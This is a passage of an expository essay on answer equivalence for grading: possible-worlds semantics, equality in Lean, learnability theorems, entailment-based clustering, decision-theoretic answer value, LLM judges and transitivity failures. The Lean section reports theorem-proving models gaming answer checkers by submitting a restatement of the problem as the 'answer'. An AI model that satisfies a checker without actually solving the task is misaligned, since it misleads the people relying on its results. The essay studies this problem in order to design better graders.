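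An answer can be as good as the reference without being the same answer. In QUASI, 97.7% of the questions have more than one group of answers, and only 11% of the pairs of sentences belong to the same group. Some of these answers may be false, because the workers judged only whether a sentence answered the question. Still, "Coffee can relieve headache" and "Coffee can help with weight loss" could both be good answers to the question about health, and a grader who had one as the reference would mark the other wrong.

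### True, complete and empty

Denotational equality can be too lenient a standard, because an answer can have the same denotation as a good one without being good itself. Suppose someone asks who can open the server room and hears "The people who can open it". The reply is true and leaves nobody out. Zhang's *Short answers as tests* discusses the same kind of reply to "Who smiled?" The short answer "The one(s) who smiled" is bound to be true and complete, but people usually don't accept it, because it follows from the question and tells them nothing new.

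In Zhang's analysis, the question "Who smiled?" introduces a definite topic, the people who smiled, whoever they are. A good short answer adds information about them. "Mary and Max" does this by identifying them, but "the ones who smiled" doesn't, because it only equates them with themselves.

Comparing sets of worlds correctly distinguishes the two answers in this example. "The people who can open it can open it" is true in all eight worlds of the server room (trivially in the world where nobody can), while "Ana and Ben", as a complete list, is true only in AB. A grader who compared only extensions would miss the difference, since both answers pick out Ana and Ben in the actual world.

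The protection disappears when the correct answer could not have been false. The correct answer to "What is 17 × 24?" is "408", and this reply is true in every possible world because 17 × 24 is 408 in all of them. The reply "17 × 24" is also true in every world, since 17 × 24 always equals itself. The two replies therefore have the same denotation, but a pupil who wrote "17 × 24" on an exam would get no marks.

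The same problem arises throughout mathematics. "No" in reply to "Is there a largest prime number?" is true in every world too, so it has the same denotation as "408" in reply to the question about 17 × 24. The wrong answers "407" and "12" are both true in no world, so they also count as the same answer, even though one looks like a slip and the other like a guess. On Groenendijk and Stokhof's theory, the multiplication question has only one cell, so it is settled before anyone answers it.

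The eight worlds could not represent "The people with keys", but we could fix that by adding facts about keys, which gave us 64 worlds. Adding facts doesn't help here, because a set of worlds records which possibilities a sentence rules out, and a necessary truth rules out none. However many facts we add, 17 × 24 is 408 in every possible world.

A pupil may know what "17", "24", "×" and "408" mean and still have to do the multiplication. This counts against a reply that a defender of sets of worlds might give, that the pupil really learns something about words: "17 × 24" and "408" stand for the same number. That information does rule out some worlds, such as those where people use "×" for addition.

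#### What finer notions of content would add

One alternative is to give contents a structure. The content of "17 × 24" would then have parts, multiplication and the numbers 17 and 24, while the content of "408" would just be a number. Two contents are the same only if they have the same parts in the same arrangement. Another alternative is to add *impossible worlds*, ways that things could not be, such as one where 17 × 24 is 398. "17 × 24 is 408" then rules out that world, but "17 × 24 is 17 × 24" does not.

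Either approach separates the two replies, but it also makes the standard stricter elsewhere. If structure counts, "Ana and Ben" may differ from "Ben and Ana", and "not unfriendly" from "friendly". With impossible worlds, the result depends on which ones we admit. If we include worlds where Ana and Ben can open the door but Ben and Ana cannot, those two answers also have different denotations. Either approach can make the standard less lenient about arithmetic, but it risks making the standard even less suitable for the answers people write.

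We also can't tell from finer contents which of the two replies is the answer. Suppose the exam question were "Write 408 as a product of two whole numbers below 30." Now "17 × 24" is correct and "408" earns no marks, though the contents of both expressions are the same as before. So a grader needs to know what form of answer the question calls for, as well as what each answer denotes.

### Three levels of equality in Lean

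The same problem has come up in work on AI systems that solve mathematical problems in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions and proofs that a computer can check. Liu and colleagues require a model to find an answer and prove that it meets the conditions of the problem. In their example, a model asked to calculate the limit of 2/*n* as *n* grows without bound can meet both requirements by submitting the expression "the limit of 2/*n*" itself, though a human marker would want "0".

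To decide whether an answer matches the reference, one could use any of three relations between expressions in Lean. Liu and colleagues rank them by strictness:

- *Syntactic equality* requires the same structure. Extra spaces make no difference, but *x* + 0 and *x* are unequal.
- *Definitional equality* requires that Lean's built-in conversion rules can turn one expression into the other, for example by renaming a variable or applying a function to its argument. When 1 and 2 are real numbers, 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 are still unequal in this sense.
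- *Propositional equality* requires only that there is a proof that the two expressions are equal.

The first two relations are too strict for grading, since nobody would fail a pupil for writing 1 + 2 instead of 2 + 1. Propositional equality accepts that pair. It also handles wrong answers better than sets of worlds do, because it compares the numbers themselves and so distinguishes 407 from 12.

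But Liu and colleagues find propositional equality too weak. Suppose a problem asks for all real numbers *x* for which *x*² − 1 = 0, and the reference answer is the set {−1, 1}. A model could submit "the set of all *x* for which *x*² − 1 = 0", and Lean can prove that this is the same set, even though the model has only restated the problem. Similarly, if a problem asks the solver to simplify √(28*x*) · √(15*x*) · √(21*x*), the original expression is provably equal to the reference answer, 42*x*√(5*x*). The request to simplify concerns the answer's form, and Liu and colleagues admit that they have no clear measure of how simple an expression is.

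They therefore define a correct answer as one that satisfies the problem and agrees with human intuition about what counts as answering. They approximate the second condition, which isn't mathematical, by accepting an answer only if a few simple, automatic proof methods can show that it equals a reference answer that a person has already put into a suitable form.

The experiments suggest that this matters in practice. On 324 problems from undergraduate competitions, the theorem-proving model LeanSTaR found an answer and a valid proof for 41% of the problems, but none of these answers matched the reference. On an easier set of 387 problems, its answer matched for 23.5% of the problems, and for another 20.9% it proved an answer that did not match. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained to prove theorems learn to give any expression that lets them complete the proof. Some of the rejected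 answers may still be good, because some problems ask for one example and have several good answers, and the simple proof methods may have failed to recognise some answers that were equal to the reference.

Liu and colleagues also tested a stricter set-up in which the model derives its answer step by step from the conditions of the problem. This was meant to bring solutions closer to the way people reason. They note that a model could still cheat by restating the problem, but proven answers that failed to match fell to about 1% of the problems or fewer. However, the model solved fewer problems in the easier set, at most 15.5%. This test also used a different model and different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step-by-step rule.

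### Can anyone test for equality from what people assert?

Outside mathematics, a grader also needs a way to tell whether two sentences have the same denotation. Nobody can list all the worlds, and language models learn largely from text. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Others replied that text contains indirect evidence about meaning, because people tend to assert what they believe. A programmer who writes a test stating that *x* equals 3 presumably expects the test to pass. Similarly, someone who writes "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" gives a reader evidence that "this cat" and "the cat that Mary owns" refer to the same animal.

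In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much an ideal learner could learn from this evidence. They imagine a learner that can query an *oracle*, which is never wrong. Each query consists of two expressions and a context, meaning the text before and after them, and the oracle returns whether the two have the same value in that context. After finitely many queries, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A separate program without access to the oracle then receives two representations and a context, and must decide whether the expressions have the same value there. The learner succeeds for a class of languages if the same method gives the right verdict for every language in the class, in every context.

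Their first theorem is a positive result about *strongly transparent* languages, in which an expression has the same value in every context where it makes sense. Simple arithmetic is an example, since "2 + 6" is 8 wherever it occurs. The learner can go through all possible strings of characters in a fixed order, ask the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and stop at the first that does. It then represents the expression by that string's position in the order. "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" get the same position because the search stops at the same string for both. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

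This method depends on equality being an equivalence relation. Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can also recover other relations, such as entailment, if the oracle answers questions about them. But the representations then grow exponentially with the length of the expression, rather than linearly, as they do for equality.

Words like "she" and "the door" take different values in different contexts, and so do variables in a computer program. The second theorem states that for some languages with such expressions, no learner can succeed. The proof uses short Python programs. Each defines a function that checks whether a number *n* is smaller than a fixed number M, then prints either the function's result or "True". The number *n* is visible in the program, but M is not. M has a different value in each language of the class, and in one it is infinite. The learner has to represent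 the function so that the second program can tell in which contexts the function has the same value as "True".

Suppose M is infinite. The oracle then replies that the function equals "True" in every context the learner asks about. The learner must stop at some point, say after trying values of *n* up to 1,000. If M had been 1,001, the oracle would have given the same replies, so the learner would have produced the same representations. But the right verdicts for *n* = 1,001 differ, because 1,001 is smaller than infinity and not smaller than 1,001. The second program has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict, which must be wrong in one of them. The same argument works wherever the learner stops.

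Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, because knowing M makes all of these programs easy to evaluate, but someone who doesn't know M can never work it out for certain. They also sketch an English version, in which the speaker mentions "a number" without saying which, and the learner has to work out the truth conditions of "*n* is less than it".

#### Limits of the theorem

The impossibility result holds only if *n* has no upper limit. If we know that *n* never exceeds a million, the learner can find what it needs to know about M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries. The theorem also requires a correct verdict in every case. A grader who is right 99% of the time would fail this standard but could still be very useful. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder to learn than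 code.

The values in Merrill and colleagues' main theorems depend only on the surrounding text, not on how the world is. An appendix adds possible worlds in two ways. In one, a single author asserts that two expressions are equal only if they agree in every world the author considers possible. Merrill and colleagues say that results like their two theorems still hold, but their argument has a gap. They reduce each expression to a single value, which for a sentence is "true" only if the sentence is true in all those worlds. "Ana can open it" and "Ben can open it" may be false in different worlds. They would then have the same value, although the author would not assert that they are equal. We can repair this by letting the value of a sentence be the set of worlds where it is true. The author's assertions of equality then directly reflect whether the expressions have the same denotation, and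 the original proofs apply, at least with finitely many worlds.

The other version resembles the text that language models learn from. It has many authors with different beliefs, so an assertion of equality shows only that two expressions agree in some author's world. Merrill and colleagues prove that even unlimited evidence of this kind may not settle whether two expressions have the same value. For example, someone who writes "The people with keys are Ana and Ben" gives good evidence that the two expressions had the same extension on that occasion, but not that they have the same denotation.

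Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, use probabilities to reach a similar conclusion about the meaning a speaker intends. They split the uncertainty left after hearing an utterance into the part that context would remove and the part that would remain even with context. Suppose you overhear "Ana" and know only that the question was either "Who can open the server room?" or "Who has gone home?", with equal probability. You have one bit of uncertainty about what the speaker meant, and knowing the question would remove all of it. Until you know it, no analysis of the word "Ana" will let you guess correctly more than half the time. Cheng and Cotterell prove upper limits of this kind for any system that has only the utterance, however much text it has learned from.

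Cheng and Cotterell tested one such limit with Mandarin, where speakers may leave out a pronoun that is obvious from the situation. For example, someone can ask "Have chewing gum?" after dinner and mean "Do you have chewing gum?" About a fifth of the 904,996 short television subtitles in their collection had a missing pronoun. They estimated that no system could identify the intended pronoun from the utterance alone more than about 93% of the time. A simple rule, to use the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guess "I", was right 85% of the time, and the six language models they tested did little better. The largest had 14 billion parameters, so a larger one might come closer to the limit. A grader who can see the question is better placed than these models were, because the question supplies some of the missing context.

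*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) gives an earlier, more encouraging result. It assumes that each sentence is true in one fixed set of worlds, which removes the dependence on context that caused the problem with the Python programs. It also assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of every text. In the simplest case, where speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe, a sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* exactly when a speaker who has just said *x* is as likely to say *y* next as to repeat *x*.

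For example, suppose there are four equally likely worlds, depending on whether Ana and Ben can each open the door, and a speaker can say only "Ana can", "Ana and Ben can", or nothing more. In the world where both can, the speaker has three options, each with probability 1/3. In the world where only Ana can, the speaker has two, "Ana can" and stopping, each with probability 1/2. The text "Ana and Ben can. Ana can." has probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/36. Saying "Ana and Ben can" twice has the same probability, so "Ana and Ben can" entails "Ana can". The text "Ana can. Ana and Ben can." also has probability 1/36, but saying "Ana can" twice has probability 13/144, because it can occur in two worlds. So "Ana can" does not entail "Ana and Ben can". Two sentences have the same denotation when the test succeeds in both directions.

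Because real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, Merrill and colleagues prove a version for speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it. For these speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when the odds of saying *y* rather than stopping are the same after *x* as after *y*. Intuitively, once a speaker has said *x*, adding something that *x* entails is as uninformative as repeating oneself.

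The practical obstacle is the amount of data the test needs. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying it to four-word sentences by counting how often they occur would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was trained on. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but in 2022 Merrill and colleagues doubted that such estimates were accurate enough for rare sentences.

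Even with perfect probabilities, the test would have a problem with arithmetic. It would count "17 × 24 is 408" and "17 × 24 is 17 × 24" as entailing each other, because they are true in the same worlds.

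## Which weaker relations could replace exact equality?

A grader who gives up exact equality has to decide which differences between answers to ignore. Of at least six other relations, some compare what the answers say, and others compare what the asker can do with them. The relations also differ in their logical properties, which matters when sorting many answers into groups.

### Mutual entailment

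Two answers to a question *mutually entail* each other when a reader who knows the question can infer each from the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this relation to measure the uncertainty in a language model's answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. The entropy (a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain) is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, and 0.33 if the first two count as the same answer.

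Kuhn and colleagues use a classifier to decide which answers to merge. The classifier is a small language model that labels whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They attach the question to each answer, because "Paris" alone entails nothing, and compare the resulting texts two at a time. Two answers count as having the same meaning if the label is "entailment" in both directions.

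On a strict reading, mutual entailment is the same as denotational equality. In practice it is looser, because readers draw ordinary inferences without searching for remote exceptions. Most people would infer "nine-ish" from "around nine", and vice versa, without needing a cut-off for either phrase. Mutual entailment therefore works for vague words and, to some extent, for rounding.

In the server room example, a reader who knows that the team is Ana, Ben and Chen can infer "Everyone but Chen" from the complete list "Ana and Ben", and vice versa. A classifier given only the question and the two answers doesn't have this information, but we can add it to the question. If we also add the key register, "The people with keys" matches too.

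Mutual entailment still separates answers that differ in detail. "Ana and Ben, who got their keys in March" entails "Ana and Ben", but the reverse does not hold. Even close paraphrases can fail the test. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) includes the pair "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and "Mitochondria provides energy to cells in the body". A classifier found no mutual entailment between them, although they scored 0.974 out of 1 on a similarity measure. That result is defensible, since producing something is not the same as providing it, but a biology teacher would accept either sentence. Mutual entailment also cannot distinguish "17 × 24" from "408", because each follows from the other.

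*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proves that the relation "true if and only if the other is true" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Two answers have the same meaning only if this relation holds between them in every world under consideration, because any two answers that are true in the actual world satisfy it there, even "Ana can" and "Ben can", though they differ in meaning.

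A classifier's verdicts may not be symmetric or transitive. It judges each pair separately, so it could match A with B and B with C but not A with C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) distinguishes the yes-or-no test, which its users treat as symmetric and transitive, from scores for how strongly one answer entails another, which can change when the two answers are swapped.

### One-way adequacy

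Graders usually accept an answer that says more than the reference, provided the addition is relevant. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines when one answer can replace another. The replacement must contain at least all the relevant information in the other answer, and it must not add anything misleading or too much superfluous material. Relevance depends on the question and on the text that both answers come from.

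For example, one question in their data is which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans. The reference answer is "HIV/AIDS", and human raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" as an improvement. Omissions, however, can make an answer unacceptable. "Rain" cannot replace "infrequent rain" when the question is what else is typical of Southern California's weather besides sunny days. But the question can also make an omission harmless. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most.

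By this standard "Ana and Ben" can replace "Ana", but "Ana" cannot replace "Ana and Ben". The remark about getting keys in March is acceptable unless the rater finds it excessive. Raters can also reject empty replies, because Bulian and colleagues ask them what an answer would convey to someone asking the question. "The people who can open it" conveys nothing to that person, and "17 × 24" conveys less than "408". These judgments depend on what the raters count as information, which we can't determine from a set of worlds.

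The relation is deliberately asymmetric. Requiring adequacy in both directions would make it symmetric, but an answer that improved on the reference would then fail. The relation is also not fully transitive. A series of acceptable replacements can't omit anything from the original answer, but superfluous material can build up. Someone might add "who got their keys in March" to "Ana and Ben", then "from the caretaker", then "on a rainy Tuesday". A rater might accept each addition and still find that the final version contains far too much to replace "Ana and Ben".

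### Settling the question in the same way

Another option is to ignore everything in an answer that has no bearing on the question. In the partition theory, a question Q divides the worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. Potts (2007), in *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2*, describes how far an answer p settles Q by collecting the cells that p leaves open:

Ans(p, Q) = {q ∈ Q : p ∩ q ≠ ∅}

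Two answers settle Q in the same way when they leave the same cells open. For example, if Bart asks whether Sam is happy at his new job, "Yes" and "Yes, and he hasn't been to jail yet" both leave open only the cell where Sam is happy.

Likewise, "Ana and Ben" and "Ana and Ben, who got their keys in March" both leave only the cell where exactly those two can open the door. Ignoring details that don't bear on the question helps considerably with long answers. The two careful writers who agreed on each of ten details with probability 0.9 rarely gave equal answers, but if only two of those details bear on the question, their answers settle it the same way at least 81% of the time.

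A comparison that ignores the rest of an answer can miss errors and useful information. The longer answer leaves the same cell open even if its detail about the keys is false, so a grader would have to check the extra material separately. In another of Potts's examples, someone asks "Is Ali in room 443?" and hears "No, she's in room 434." A plain "no" settles the question equally well but is much less useful to someone looking for Ali.

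Partial answers raise a different problem. "The people with keys" leaves all eight cells open, so it settles the question no better than "I don't know", even though an asker with the key register would much prefer the first. In arithmetic the relation is worse than exact equality. "What is 17 × 24?" has only one cell, and every reply that could be true leaves it open, so "408" settles the question no better than "It is raining".

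Some theorists use extra content to break ties. In Groenendijk and Stokhof's ordering, which Potts adopts, the less informative of two answers is better if both leave the same cells open. Van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, explains that the longer answer takes more effort to process. The ordering ranks "Yes" above the remark about jail, but it also ranks "No" above "No, she's in room 434". Bulian and colleagues' raters, who reward relevant additions, would probably disagree about Ali.

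Two answers settle the question in the same way when they leave the same cells open. This is an equivalence relation. If each answer has a label, here its set of open cells, and two answers match when their labels are the same, then matching is reflexive, symmetric and transitive.

### Agreement on follow-up questions

People often ask a question because they need the answer for something else, so we might compare two answers by what they imply about later questions. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (Claypoole, Gong and colleagues, 2025) treats two statements as equivalent if they can answer the same questions and their answers are consistent. The paper uses this idea to split documents into question and answer pairs that don't overlap.

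If any follow-up question is allowed, this relation is the same as exact equality. Suppose one answer is true in some world and another isn't. We can then ask whether that world is the actual one. The second answer implies "no", but the first leaves the matter open. For example, "Ana and Ben can" allows that Chen can too, while "Ana and Ben", as a complete list, does not. Only the complete list implies an answer to the follow-up "Can all three open it?"

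The relation becomes weaker only if we fix a shorter list of follow-up questions. Two answers then match if they give the same result ("yes", "no" or "not settled") for each question on the list. Suppose the list is "Can Ana open it?", "Can Ben open it?" and "Can Chen open it?" The answer "Ana and Ben", read as complete, matches "Everyone but Chen" and any version with details about keys. But "Exactly one of them can" matches "I don't know", because neither settles any of the three questions. Adding "How many people can open it?" to the list would distinguish those two answers.

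The choice of list therefore determines which differences matter. In the amplification example, a person learned that Ana had access and wrongly recorded that only one person did. A grader who knows that the model's answers will be used for a count can put the count on the list, and "Ana" then won't match "Ana and Ben". However, people don't always know what they will ask next.

We can also use follow-up questions to distinguish "17 × 24" from "408", but only if we consider what a particular reader can work out. A perfect reasoner can tell from either reply that the product is more than 400, while a pupil who cannot yet multiply can tell this only from "408".

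This also affects Claypoole and colleagues' claim of transitivity, which says that if C can answer B's question and B can answer A's question, then C can answer A's question. That holds for perfect reasoners, but a pupil may manage each step and fail to combine them. Comparing results on a fixed list is still transitive, because each answer has one row of results for each reader.

Claypoole and colleagues also define a *distance* between two statements. It is 1 minus the number of questions that both can answer, divided by the number that at least one can answer. With the three questions about Ana, Ben and Chen, the incomplete answer "Ana can" settles one, "Ana and Ben can" settles two, and the complete list settles all three. The distances are:

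- 1/2 between "Ana can" and "Ana and Ben can"
- 1/3 between "Ana and Ben can" and the complete list
- 2/3 between "Ana can" and the complete list

A grader who accepts any distance up to 1/2 will match "Ana and Ben can" with both "Ana can" and the complete list, but will not match those two with each other.

Another flaw is that the distance can be 0 between statements that contradict each other. In Claypoole and colleagues' example, "The sky is blue" and "The sky is not blue" are at distance 1/2, because both can answer "Is the sky blue?" but only one can answer "What color is the sky?" If we ask only the first question, the distance is 0. Their definition of equivalence requires consistent replies, so the count should require them too.

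### Serving the asker's decision equally well

None of these relations gives a natural way to count "Ana" and "Ben" as equally good, although either name will do for someone who left a laptop in the server room. The same problem arises when a visitor asks where to eat near the station, and Luigi's and the Lotus Garden are both open, close by and good. "You can eat at Luigi's" and "You can eat at the Lotus Garden" are true in different worlds, and neither entails the other. They are still equally good answers, because the visitor gets a good meal either way.

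#### Mention-some answers

"Luigi's" is a mention-some answer, since it doesn't claim to name every suitable place. van Rooy, in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, argues that people's tolerance for incomplete answers can't fully explain why they accept mention-some answers. First, "John hasn't got a light" is a partial answer to "Who has got a light?" because it rules out some possibilities, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to smoke. Second, "John knows where he can buy an Italian newspaper" can be true if John knows just one of several places, and his knowledge then doesn't count as partial.

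Purpose clearly plays some role. Groenendijk and Stokhof noticed that mention-some readings disappear when nobody's goals are involved. For example, "Where you can get gas depends on what day it is" is about all the places that sell gas. Purpose also affects how precise an answer must be. In an example from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg, a traveller who is about to step off a plane and says that she is in Helsinki knows where she is. If she says the same thing to a taxi driver as she gets out of his taxi in Helsinki, he may conclude that she doesn't.

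#### What an answer is worth

Van Rooy makes this precise with decision theory. The asker has to choose among several actions. Each action *a* has a payoff U(a, w) in each world *w*, and the asker assigns each world a probability P(w). The expected payoff of an action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

An answer changes the asker's probabilities, and the asker then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The answer's value is the expected payoff of the best action after hearing it, minus the expected payoff of the best action before.

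Suppose an Italian tourist in Amsterdam can walk north or south to look for an Italian newspaper. Shops sell one only in the north, only in the south, or in both places, and the three possibilities are equally likely. Finding a newspaper has a utility of 2, and not finding one has a utility of 0. Without any information, either direction succeeds in two of the three cases, so the expected utility is 4/3. If the tourist hears "In the north", it rises to 2. A complete answer that also covers the south cannot raise it further, so both answers increase expected utility by 2/3.

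A mention-some answer can also be worth less than a complete one. In another of van Rooy's examples, the question is who is sick, and the possibilities are only C, only D, or both. An asker who hears just "C" doesn't know whether D is sick too, and the best action if only C is sick is a bad choice if both are. On average, complete answers are worth 2 in this example and mention-some answers 1.5. Van Rooy proves that, effort aside, asking for some cases is never worth more than asking for all of them. He concludes that people give a question its mention-some reading exactly when the two are worth the same, because the shorter answer then saves effort.

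The choice of measure matters even when mentioning some cases is as useful as mentioning all of them. Van Rooy also considers a measure that values an answer only if it changes what the asker does. Benz (2004), in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, objects to this measure. Suppose the station has Italian newspapers with probability 2/3 and the Palace, independently, with probability 1/3, so the asker plans to go to the station. "There are some at the station" doesn't change the plan and is worth 0. "There are some at the Palace" sends the asker there instead, which raises the chance of success from 2/3 to 1 and is worth 1/3. Yet both answers lead to a newspaper, and Benz thinks they should count as equally relevant. The measure that compares expected payoffs before and after the answer avoids this problem, because it values each answer at 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

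Benz's other objection applies to both measures. Because they use the asker's probabilities, a false answer can score well if the asker believes it. If the person with the laptop hears "Chen" and believes it, the answer looks as valuable as "Ana" until Chen fails to open the door. Benz therefore evaluates answers from the point of view of the expert who gives them.

#### The relation, with numbers

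Two answers serve the decision equally well, within a margin *m*, if the actions the asker would take after believing each one have expected payoffs that differ by no more than *m*. These payoffs are calculated with the best information available to the grader.

In the server room example, suppose each person is reachable with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Someone who hears "Ana" gets in with probability 0.8. Someone who hears "Ana and Ben" can try both and fails only if neither is reachable, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they get in with probability 0.96. The difference is 0.16, so the answers are equally good at a margin of 0.2 but not at 0.1.

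The right margin depends on how bad a failure would be. If failing means an hour's wait, the second name saves 0.16 × 60, or nearly ten minutes on average, which may or may not make it worth mentioning. The calculation also assumes that Ana's availability is independent of Ben's. If they are always in the same meetings, the second name adds nothing, and the two answers are equally good at any margin.

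"Ben" is exactly as good as "Ana" here, since each gives a probability of 0.8. "Everyone but Chen" is as good as "Ana and Ben" only for someone who knows the team. Suppose a check is worth 1 to the security auditor if it covers everyone with access, and 0 otherwise. Then "Ana" and "Ana and Ben" are unequal for the auditor at any margin below 1.

The relation therefore allows rounding, extra detail and different good answers when they make little difference to the asker. It can also distinguish "408" from "17 × 24" if we account for what the asker can calculate. However, the grader has to know what the asker wants, and may have to guess.

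A reply can also help the asker decide what to do without answering the question. Benz imagines someone in Berlin who wants to take the next train to Potsdam and asks where to buy a ticket. The reply "There are no controllers on the trains today" may serve the traveller's purpose, although it doesn't say where to buy one. Benz sees only a difference of degree between this reply and an ordinary mention-some answer. Van Rooy suggests that we could also require an answer to be about the question. A grader who adds that requirement can reject the remark about controllers and still count the two restaurants as equally good.

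#### Does purpose explain when people may mention only some?

The linguist Yimei Xiang argues in *Complete and true* that the asker's purpose alone doesn't explain how people understand answers. The main example is "Who can chair the committee?", when John, Mary and Sue each can and the asker needs only one chair. "John" is a fine answer and doesn't suggest that nobody else can do it. But "John and Mary", with ordinary falling intonation, does suggest that Sue cannot. Two names serve the purpose at least as well as one, so the purpose can't account for the difference.

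Sentences about knowledge raise a related problem. Suppose the dean wants to meet three possible chairs. If the dean's purpose determined the reading, "John knows who can chair the committee" could mean that John knows of three people who can. Xiang says it can mean only that he knows of one such person or that he knows of all of them.

Xiang's grammatical explanation builds on a proposal by Danny Fox. On Fox's view, a true answer is complete if no other true answer is strictly more informative. If Ana and Ben both came, "Ana came" is an incomplete answer to "Who came?" because "Ana and Ben came" is more informative. Questions with "can" are different because, according to Xiang, they contain a silent "only". "John can chair" means that it is possible for only John to chair. This neither entails nor follows from the claim that it is possible for only Mary to chair, so there are several complete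 answers and the speaker may give any one.

Xiang accepts that the asker's purpose can still rule out a mention-some reading. For example, someone investigating the local gas market needs a list of all the gas stations. Xiang's objection applies to van Rooy's account of when mention-some answers are allowed, but not to his way of measuring their value. But a grader has to know how the asker will interpret an answer before calculating its value. Suppose the caretaker can also open the server room. "Ana and Ben" gives the person with the laptop a better chance of getting in than "Ana" does, but it also suggests that the caretaker can't help, so the asker may give up if neither Ana nor Ben picks up the phone.

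False suggestions can also make an answer worse. In an example Xiang discusses, Mary believes that Newstopia and PaperWorld both sell Italian newspapers, but only Newstopia does. Although she knows of one right place, "Mary knows where one can buy an Italian newspaper" is false on a prominent reading. Similarly, if Chen can't let the asker in, "Ana or Chen, either can let you in" is a worse answer than "Ana", because the asker may go to Chen first.

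### Being ranked equal by a judge

A grader can also have a judge, either a person or another model, compare the answers. The judge sees the question and both answers, which count as equally good if the judge prefers neither. A sensible judge will overlook a rounding error, treat the two restaurants as equally good, and accept "17 × 24" only when the question asked for a product.

This relation can in principle correct every fault of exact equality, but its definition doesn't ensure that a given judge will do so. A judge who doesn't know the team's members cannot tell whether "Everyone but Chen" names the same people as "Ana and Ben". Judges can also approve of an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether it answers the question.

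The relation is symmetric only if the judge gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first. Transitivity is harder to ensure, because a judge may have different reasons for preferring neither answer. Suppose someone can't choose between Luigi's and the Lotus Garden because the food is so different. If Luigi's offers a free coffee, this person will prefer Luigi's with the coffee to Luigi's without it, but may still be unable to choose between Luigi's with the coffee and the Lotus Garden. If having no preference counts as equality, both versions of Luigi's are then equal to the Lotus Garden but not to each other.

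The judge can instead score each answer separately, with only identical scores counting as ties. This relation is transitive because each answer has a single score. But the judge then has to rate Italian and Chinese food on the same scale, and how many answers tie depends on the number of points on that scale.

### What tolerance does to groups and votes

Any fixed margin for counting answers as the same can break transitivity. Suppose the question is how many people entered the server room last year, and answers that differ by 5 or less count as the same. Then 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 doesn't match 108.

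The same thing happens with usefulness. If the caretaker can open the door and is also reachable with probability 0.8, listing all three names gives a 0.992 probability of reaching someone who can open it. At a margin of 0.17, "Ana" is as good as "Ana and Ben", which is as good as "Ana, Ben and the caretaker". But "Ana" is not as good as the full list, because it falls 0.192 short.

This causes trouble for programs that sort answers into groups. Kuhn and colleagues assume that sameness of meaning is transitive, so they save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group. If we use this shortcut with a margin of 5 and always compare with the first member of a group, the groups depend on the order in which the answers arrive.

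| Order of arrival | Groups |
|---|---|
| 100, 104, 108 | {100, 104} and {108} |
| 108, 104, 100 | {108, 104} and {100} |
| 104, 100, 108 | {104, 100, 108} |

If the three numbers are equally common, the entropy is 0.64 with two groups and 0 with one. The same answers can therefore make a model look uncertain or completely certain, depending on how they are grouped.

Such a difference can change the result of an audit. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) look for topics on which one language model gives unusually uniform answers that other models don't share. They group a model's six responses to each prompt by mutual entailment. They compare a representative answer from the largest group with those of the other models only if the model's entropy is 0.3 or less. Their responses are prose, but suppose we used the same procedure for numbers with a margin of 5. A model that gave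 100, 104 and 108 twice each would pass the entropy test if 104 came first and fail it if 100 came first.

Majority voting has the same weakness. Suppose a program asks a model the same question eight times and gets 100 three times, 104 twice and 108 three times. Suppose also that its rule matches 104 with both 100 and 108, but doesn't match 100 with 108. The winner is 100 if the program groups the 104s with the 100s, and 108 if it groups them with the 108s, by five votes to three either way.

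Tests of a model's confidence can also run into this problem. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a consistent model to have the same confidence in any two equivalent responses, and it defines confidence over whole classes of equivalent responses. If numbers within 5 of each other counted as equivalent, the model would need the same confidence in 100 as in 104, and the same in 104 as in 108. Repeating this in steps of 4, we find that it would need the same confidence in 100 as in 1,000.

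Programmers can restore transitivity in two ways. They can group answers whenever a chain of matches connects them, but then 100 and 1,000 may end up together if the model has also given enough numbers in between. Or they can round every answer to the nearest ten, but this separates 104 from 106, though they differ by only 2, and groups 96 with 104, though they differ by 8. Any transitive relation that matches all numbers within 5 of each other must match all numbers.

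The table gives the formal properties of the six relations. The last column applies each relation to "Ana" and "Ben" as mention-some answers for someone who needs either person to open the door.

| Relation | Symmetric? | Transitive? | Can "Ana" and "Ben" count as equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment | Yes | Yes in logic, but a classifier's verdicts may not be | No |
| One-way adequacy | No | Not always, because small additions can add up | No |
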